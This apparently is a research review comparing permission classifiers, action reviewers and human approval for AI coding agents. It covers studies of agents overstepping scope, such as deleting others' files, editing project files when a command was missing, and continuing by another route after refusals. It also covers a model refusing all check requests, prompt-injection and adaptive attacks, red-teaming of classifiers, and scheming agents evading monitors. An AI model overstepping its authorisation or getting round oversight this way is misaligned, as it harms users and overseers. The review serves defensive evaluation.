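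Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find out who owns job abc123, but it could also read a misleading statement by the agent or in a file.

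After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy forbids users to override that kind of denial.

Auto-review's recall applies only to actions that reach it, and users can unintentionally reduce how many do. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule removes most of the protection. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, whereas OpenAI's documentation advises users to write narrower ones. Internally, OpenAI (2026) adds lists of permitted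 and forbidden internet domains, settings that employees can't override, and logs that its security team can examine.

### An independent test with an 81 percent miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an April test of auto mode on 128 operations requests. Each asked the agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete branches or old files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they identified the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the environment was. For each request, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

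The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the unauthorised ones (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 percent), compared with 17 percent in Anthropic's test.

Part of the gap arises because auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones. Unreviewed edits therefore account for about 11 of the 64 points, and the other 53 remain when only reviewed actions are counted.

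The coverage problem was worst in the file-deletion tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9 percent. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often edited the project file that recorded which items existed. Auto mode doesn't check such edits because, according to Anthropic, developers can review them later. That reason is weaker when a file controls a live system and the agent works unattended. How often this matters depends on how many projects keep live settings or records in the project folder.

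The classifier also blocked 31.9 percent of the authorised actions it reviewed, so it was not simply too lenient. Retries inflate that figure because Ji and colleagues counted each repeat of a blocked command separately. The classifier rarely flagged the deletion of a single named branch, but it flagged commands that deleted several at once more often. Its decisions seem to have depended more on how sweeping a command looked than on whether the user had authority over the target.

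### Rules that the classifier never received

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain most of the remaining gap in a follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with a third coding agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. If the agent deletes a colleague's file and the check approves it, the test counts that as a miss.

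The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. Of these, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's own check, first with the original request and then with a statement of the scope added, such as a limit to one person's files for one project. The table shows the results in percent.

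| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 84 | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, which making the check more cautious or more lenient could not have done. It also brought Claude Code's miss rate below Anthropic's 17 percent, though 24 actions are too few for a close comparison. In three runs on the same 24 actions with the original requests, Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

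The high miss rates therefore come mainly from ambiguous requests. Ji and colleagues agree that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads are so different. But in one of Anthropic's own examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job the user means. Anthropic says the classifier should block this, partly because the job might belong to someone else. By that standard, the classifier should also have blocked many of the guesses in these tests.

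A check may have the right rule but lack the information to apply it. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. In a separate comparison of nine models that used a common procedure, the checks missed 60 percent of out-of-scope job cancellations even when the scope was stated. Adding tool outputs cut this to 4 percent. With the original requests, which didn't state the scope, adding tool outputs didn't help overall, because a check can't use an owner's name without a rule about owners. Anthropic hides tool outputs from its classifier, which protects against planted instructions but can leave the classifier unable to apply a rule about ownership.

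Using a stronger model as the check didn't help much either. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Treating refusals as blocks also raised wrongful blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions from 23 to 134, more than half of the set.

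Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer rates each action on how well the user has authorised it and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as low in authorisation and medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small. An operator that wants its scope enforced would need a policy that blocks actions the user hasn't authorised, even when the risk is low.

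Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each agent with the scope included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 percent for Codex, and from 21 to 49 percent for Qwen Code. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key. Real users may leave out a condition or state it wrongly. An operator can still write lasting rules, such as "delete only files that belong to the person asking", so users don't have to repeat them.

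### Google's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud offers semantic governance policies, which check the tool calls of a company's agents against rules that the company writes in plain English. The policies entered public preview on 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). In October, Google extended them to agents that use other companies' models, including Claude. A November update lets one central project apply its policies to agents in several other projects.

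Google Cloud describes the process in four steps:

1. The agent sends the user's request to its language model, and the model proposes a tool call.
2. A gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent. It sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with the conversation and the company's rules.
3. The engine, which uses a language model, checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it obeys the rules. The call must pass both tests.
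4. If the call passes, the agent receives it. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a denial message that gives a reason.

If a company forbids automatic refunds above $75 and a customer asks for $89 back, the engine should deny the refund because it breaks the rule, even though it matches the request. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes sending an email, the call should fail the first test because it doesn't match the request, even if no rule mentions email.

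The engine reads the rules as written, which avoids the errors that arise when rules are translated into formal specifications, but each verdict depends on how a model interprets a sentence. A program that compares two numbers would enforce the $75 limit more reliably. A language model is more useful for rules that need interpretation, though even in those rules Google Cloud advises against vague terms such as "reasonable" and "too expensive".

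In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids the agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user tells the agent that a vice-president has approved the campaign and its $50,000 budget. The engine allows the call because the conversation now documents the approval, although nothing in the example confirms that the vice-president gave it. A company that needs real approval should have the tool check for an approval record that the user can't create or change.

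Like any action check, the engine acts only on tool calls and ignores ordinary conversation.

The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* make the gateway fail closed if it can't reach the engine. Operators can turn off the check against the user's request and keep only their own rules, but Google Cloud warns that this weakens protection against planted instructions. The engine can't check models that stream their responses. In a sample log entry, approving one refund takes 1,859 tokens, so checks could add noticeably to the cost of an agent that makes many small calls.

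Google's overview gives no error rates for the engine. Operators can measure their own with a dry-run mode, which records the engine's decisions without blocking any calls. They would then have to review a sample of the calls the engine would have allowed as well as those it would have denied, because all the false negatives are among the allowed calls.

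## Wrappers compared with human approval

Claude Code's auto mode missed 17 percent of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test, but it may still be safer than the check it replaces, which is usually a person who reads a prompt and clicks "approve". In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of prompts, and by August the figure was 97 percent. Users get so used to the prompts that they stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

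A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. To measure how well people review commands, researchers have to show them some dangerous ones.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run anything harmful. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

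| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89 percent. Using both checks would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

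Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue likely explains the decline, but it can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that asking the reviewer about every action let more danger through than asking about 64 to 72 percent of them, though this result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue.

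The experiment compares only recall. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often auto mode would have blocked the same ones. Auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4 percent in March, which suggests that it doesn't catch dangerous commands simply by blocking everything, but that figure comes from different commands.

### Objections to the experiment

The testers did not work on their own code, so they had little to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 76.6 percent said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A tester who approved a deletion in a disposable environment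 may have correctly judged that it didn't matter.

Ordinary users may not be very careful. In the same survey, only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent approved by default, and 33.6 percent had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. People protecting their own work probably catch more than 13.6 percent, but they would have to catch more than six times that to match auto mode.

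Poor prompts may explain some of the failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current systems present the agent's processing in the agent's own terms and neglect what a supervisor needs to understand. People might therefore do better with prompts that describe a command's effects, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

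Anthropic also sells the product. It doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, and if there were only a few, the 89 percent may depend heavily on which ones the vendor chose. Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in its account but "paid developers" in a chart caption, so their level of expertise is unclear.

Using clearly dangerous commands probably favoured auto mode, which has written rules against many of them. Auto mode is weaker when an action is dangerous only because the user meant something narrower. Ji and colleagues measured an 81 percent miss rate on ambiguous requests of this kind. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old files knows which files they meant, but the classifier may not. An experiment with such requests could find a much smaller gap, or even a reversed one.

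### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

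Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the gap could come from how the pipeline flags sessions. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flags all 20. If it also flags 300 harmless manual sessions and 800 harmless auto mode sessions, the harmful share is 6.3 percent for manual mode (20 of 320) and 2.4 percent for auto mode (20 of 820). These results would match Anthropic's even though the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if the pipeline flags sessions for dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked. Other flagging patterns could hide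 part of a real advantage for auto mode.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have had different tasks or habits from other users. Their sessions may also have run longer without interruption, which would have given the agent more chances to do harm and made auto mode look worse.

Using a model to grade sessions could bias the result in auto mode's favour. A language model has already allowed the harmful actions that remain in auto mode sessions, and a grader with similar blind spots may miss them too. People could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions from both modes, including sessions the pipeline did not flag.

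Manual mode also lets users skip reviewing some commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these users had rules so broad that auto mode would suspend them. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison can't show how well people review commands, but it is still useful for choosing a default because it reflects how people use manual mode.

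### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan appears before work starts and shows what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work to get approval for a single command.

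A plan also gives users more to disagree with than a single step does. If users had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, independently, they would reject 39 percent of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they examined each step no more carefully than they would on its own.

Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with developers, planning with an agent helps settle the requirements and match the user's intent. A user may therefore reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature. Users may also ask for plans mainly on large or unclear tasks, where a first attempt is more likely to be wrong.

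Rejecting a plan also has a broader effect than rejecting a command. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Rejecting a plan lets a user rule out a whole approach, which is a good reason to show people plans even if they are no better at spotting danger in plans than in commands.

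### How well people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. The study analysed results from 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Its two-by-two design varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it carried the plan out. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

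The table covers the 127 participants who could not edit the plans. The ranges give the results for the groups with and without control over execution. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when participants could change nothing.

| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted it | Correct outcomes without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
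| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 3–6% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 13–16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed plans and about 13 percent of the sound ones, so their distrust did not indicate which plans were flawed. They were not always wrong to trust a flawed plan, however, because the agent still paid the credit card correctly in 78 percent of cases. The clearest failure was the currency task, where most participants trusted a plan that never worked. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step.

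Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On the five-point quality scale, the currency plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.3, but the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People can therefore intervene often without improving plans, so a 39 percent rejection rate is weak evidence that users catch dangerous ones.

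Participants' involvement during execution helped more on the trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Giving participants control over the agent's actions raised correct outcomes from 6 to 23 percent. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement consistently improved the results.

The study used a model that is now obsolete, and the flaws were mistakes such as a missing action, not hidden dangers. Participants also had to understand an unfamiliar plan format to notice some of these flaws. Developers reading plans for their own projects may do better.

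The timing of confirmation requests also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study with 48 participants, found that confirming at intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.5 percent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

### Conditions in which people catch more

People stopped far more unwanted actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were actions beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these unwanted actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

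The prompts described each action in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. The overreach was also easy to notice and sometimes welcome. For example, 88 percent of these participants approved an unrequested call to the airport. The higher rate therefore isn't evidence of how the same people would handle shell commands over a working day.

In a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 screened the actions and referred only the doubtful ones to the participants. It referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time. Blocking every referred action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions. Having people decide the doubtful cases restored useful actions but gave up much of the protection.

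A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about under those rules. An operator shouldn't assume that users who want control will set firm limits.

Supervision can also help when people are willing to stop the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision improved avoidance of manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. Participants often did this by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, so some of the protection left the work unfinished.

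Careful experts may be much better at reviewing actions than average users. Anthropic concedes that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Experienced users also oversee agents in ways that approval clicks don't capture. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which these users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual.

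The best evidence on expertise comes from reviews of finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the visible checks. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

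Even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects. Programmers' confidence was also an unreliable sign of success. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the failed attempts for which they gave a rating. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Few people could spend nearly 11 minutes on each of the dozens or hundreds of prompts that an agent can produce in a day, but they could for a few irreversible actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

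## Tests with planted instructions and simulated attacks

Most of the error rates so far come from agents that were trying to help. An agent that deletes the wrong branch by mistake isn't trying to evade the check, whereas an attacker can try many versions of an attack and keep the ones that get past it.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker, like an agent that resubmits an unsafe plan, is more likely to get past a check with repeated attempts. If a check catches 99.3 percent of attacks, there is about an even chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will get through. A real attacker may do better, because they can learn from each failure what to change, and an attack that works once may succeed against many users of the same product.

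Researchers distinguish static attacks, whose text is fixed in advance, from adaptive ones, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defended system responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against strong adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model break its own rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the majority of the 12 had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

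*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap with agents. The researchers took the success rate of the most successful attack against each defence and averaged these rates. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the average was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. The choice of cases may explain part of the increase, since the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. Most of the defences tried to recognise planted text or trained the model to ignore it, so the figures may not apply to wrappers that check actions.

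An adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker's search was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting prompt injection, tried an automated attacker that scored zero against most configurations and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this result as evidence of robustness.

Conventional code may resist attacks better than a model does. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This task suits a filter unusually well because a program can search for a known secret, whereas it can't identify an unauthorised payment by searching for a fixed string.

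### Instructions that arrive after the goal gate

A goal gate can't catch planted instructions because it runs before the agent reads them. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to summarise the emails about a delayed flight. The gate correctly accepts this request because it is harmless and in scope. If one of the emails contains an attacker's instructions, the agent reads them only when a tool returns that email. Running the gate again on the customer's next message wouldn't help, because the customer has done nothing wrong.

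A plan made before the agent reads any outside material can help detect when planted instructions have changed the agent's actions. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), a separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes down the expected calls. The wrapper compares each of the agent's calls with this reference. It allows exact matches and blocks any call to a tool that isn't in the reference. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, an LLM judges whether the difference is harmless.

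Gong and Deng instructed the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the test would measure the wrapper and not the agent's own resistance. On a fixed benchmark of 1,054 cases, attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time without the wrapper and never with it. The wrapper's overall false positive rate was 1.49 percent. The rules alone also stopped every attack, but they wrongly blocked 27 percent of benign cases in one half of the benchmark and 38 percent in the other, mostly because of small differences in arguments.

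They attribute the perfect score to the planner's isolation from the planted text. That explanation works for unexpected tools but is weaker for tool arguments, because the judge that compares arguments also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the planted text may have influenced. *IPIGuard* (2025) points out that an attack needs no extra tool if it can change the arguments of one that the user's task already requires.

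For tasks that can't be fully planned from the request, *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict only which tools are plausible at the next step. A later audit uses that prediction as a reference rather than a strict list of permitted tools. The agent makes the prediction before the newest tool result arrives, so that result can't affect it, though planted text from an earlier step could.

### Finding the action to block

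An attacked agent usually still does some legitimate work, so the wrapper has to pick out the harmful actions. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this using Claude Code and Codex. It pairs each of 479 successful attacks with an ordinary run of the same task. In 81 percent of the attacked runs, the agent still fully completed the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result might have noticed nothing.

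The researchers labelled 3,112 actions from these runs. They marked an action as one to block only if it resulted from the planted content and advanced the attacker's goal. Each check received the proposed action and the history before it, but not the action's result.

Their own check, PAA, breaks an action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces each part to its source. A model judges whether the user's task justifies the source's influence, and a program confirms that the passages the model cites exist. All figures below are percentages, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge.

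| Check | Claude Code, recall | Claude Code, false positives | Codex, recall | Codex, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | 86.1 | 6.0 | 86.0 | 7.7 |
| ARGUS, the best alternative | 44.1 | 32.5 | 47.3 | 15.8 |

PAA is much better than ARGUS on both measures, but it would still interrupt many legitimate tasks. The ordinary runs averaged 2.6 reviewed actions on Claude Code and 3.7 on Codex. If false alarms were independent and equally common in these runs, PAA would interrupt about 15 percent of ordinary tasks on Claude Code and 25 percent on Codex.

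The researchers tested PAA on attacks designed to fool the agents and excluded attacks on PAA itself. PAA's recall could therefore be considerably lower against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Separating the wrapper from the model

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products' wrappers against planted instructions. The company used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts for each model in each mode. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. According to Anthropic, these were the success rates:

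| Models | Product | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

In the bottom row, auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, a reduction of about 69 percent. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. If the 0.09 percent average covers the same three Claude models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The perfect score with auto mode is therefore mainly evidence that the models resist these attacks, since the result would have been nearly the same if auto mode had done nothing.

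Besides the classifier that checks actions, auto mode runs a probe that scans tool results for planted instructions. When the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context. The evaluation didn't measure the classifier and the probe separately.

With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent if the attempts were independent. But the ten attempts at each scenario are not really independent, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4 percent.

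Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic, which reduces the concern about who paid for the test. But the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the comparison. They might transfer better to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic might have trained its newer models to resist similar attacks, so it is unclear which models any bias would favour. None of the compared models faced attacks optimised against it or its wrapper.

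The two products' scores may also have changed. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could perform differently. The test used Trajectory Labs' own connection to the browser, so it left out the protections built into each company's browser extension.

Later that August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80 percent of the time. A system can therefore score perfectly on 72 scenarios and still have a serious weakness outside them.

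### Tests aimed at the check itself

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot that targeted auto mode directly. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo then shared some successful attacks and recommendations with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its environment.

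Apollo repeated the test with a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and hidden attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the hidden set is better evidence of progress on new attacks. If the classifier also missed 12 percent of the hidden attacks originally, it would now miss about 7.8 percent of them (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02). Anthropic doesn't report whether false positives rose. It warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

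Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the design questions that the pilot raised. One is whether a check should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking the change when it is written stops harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the attack. Another question is how much the check should read, and Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about this.

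OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review produced higher scores. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside destinations. When they included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2 percent. They say Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

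On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a collection of recorded attacks, Auto-review would have rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of trajectories, though some of those rejections might have come after the damage was done.

These recall figures are far higher than the 69 percent reduction in the Trajectory Labs test. The two tests used different attacks and probably different versions of the product. OpenAI's figures also cover only cases that reach the reviewer, whereas Trajectory Labs tested the whole product, so its result is closer to what an operator needs to know.

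Human and automated red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system, found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands that the user had not approved. OpenAI was working to fix these cases in April, but it doesn't expect Auto-review, or this kind of system in general, to guarantee security.

### Robot guardrails at three stages

Few studies compare checks at different stages on the same attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, using a simulated household robot. They gave it 300 unsafe instructions, each disguised by five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe ones. Some guardrails checked the instruction before planning, as a goal gate does, while others checked the finished plan or each action.

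The table gives results for guardrails that read only text. The bypass rate is the percentage of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervened, and the hazard rate is the percentage that ended in the harmful outcome. Both rates come from runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the robot's planner. The last column shows the guardrail's own processing time per safe task, measured with GPT-4o as the planner.

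| Guardrail | Stage | Bypass rate | Hazard rate | False positive rate | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 41.9 | n/a | n/a |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 40.3 | 17.7 | 2.7 | 0.1–0.6 |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 32.1 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 0.1–0.6 |
| MADRA | Instruction | 47.9 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 48.3 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 0.1–0.6 |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 40.3 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 0.1–0.6 |
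| RoboGuard | Plan | 92.7 | 23.7 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| AgentSpec | Action | 79.9 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| RoboSafe | Action | 22.5 | 15.1 | 74.9 | 22.8 |

Llama Guard and EMBGuard provide the cleanest comparison between checking the instruction and checking the plan because each ran at both stages. Both missed more attacks and raised more false alarms when they read the plan. The researchers suggest that the action verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context, which could explain the false alarms.

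RoboSafe had the lowest hazard rate, largely because it intervened in most runs, whether they were safe or not. It intervened in 77.5 percent of unsafe runs and 74.9 percent of safe ones. With GPT-4o as the planner, the figures were 92.8 and 91.0 percent. The researchers credit the low hazard rate to RoboSafe's position just before each action, but AgentSpec acts at the same point and missed most attacks.

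RoboGuard intervened in only 7 percent of unsafe runs, yet the hazard rate was 18 percentage points lower with it than without a guardrail. RoboGuard can send a plan back for revision, and some of those revisions may not count as interventions in the bypass rate, which could explain the mismatch.

Blocking earlier also saved time. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard's blocks on instructions ended a run after 2 to 6 percent of the time the unguarded robot needed for the same task. Its blocks on plans came after 30 to 88 percent of that time. AgentSpec's blocks on actions came after 51 to 115 percent, when the robot had carried out part of its plan.

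Adding the robot's camera image to the text raised the bypass rates of Llama Guard and EMBGuard by 15 to 33 percentage points, though it also reduced false alarms. Most of the image showed ordinary household objects, which may have made dangerous instructions seem safer.

The good results for early checks don't apply to planted instructions, because this benchmark put the attack in the user's own instruction, where a check before planning could read it.

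### When the agent is the opponent

The agent itself may also work against the wrapper. A scheming model strategically hides its aims while pursuing them. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't protect against such a model, which could make a harmful request look benign or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. However, in the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

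In *Red-Teaming Auto Mode*, Remedios, Storf and colleagues (2026) tested production checks against a deliberately adversarial agent and found that the checks missed more than 55 percent of attacks. The miss rate in the Apollo pilot was much lower, at 7 percent, but the two tests measured different things.

A monitor's measured miss rate depends on how much effort testers put into their attacks, even when the tasks stay the same. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured miss rates from 0.5 to 20.8 percent for a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production, depending on how far they optimised the attacks. An operator comparing two products' miss rates therefore needs to know how much effort went into defeating each one.
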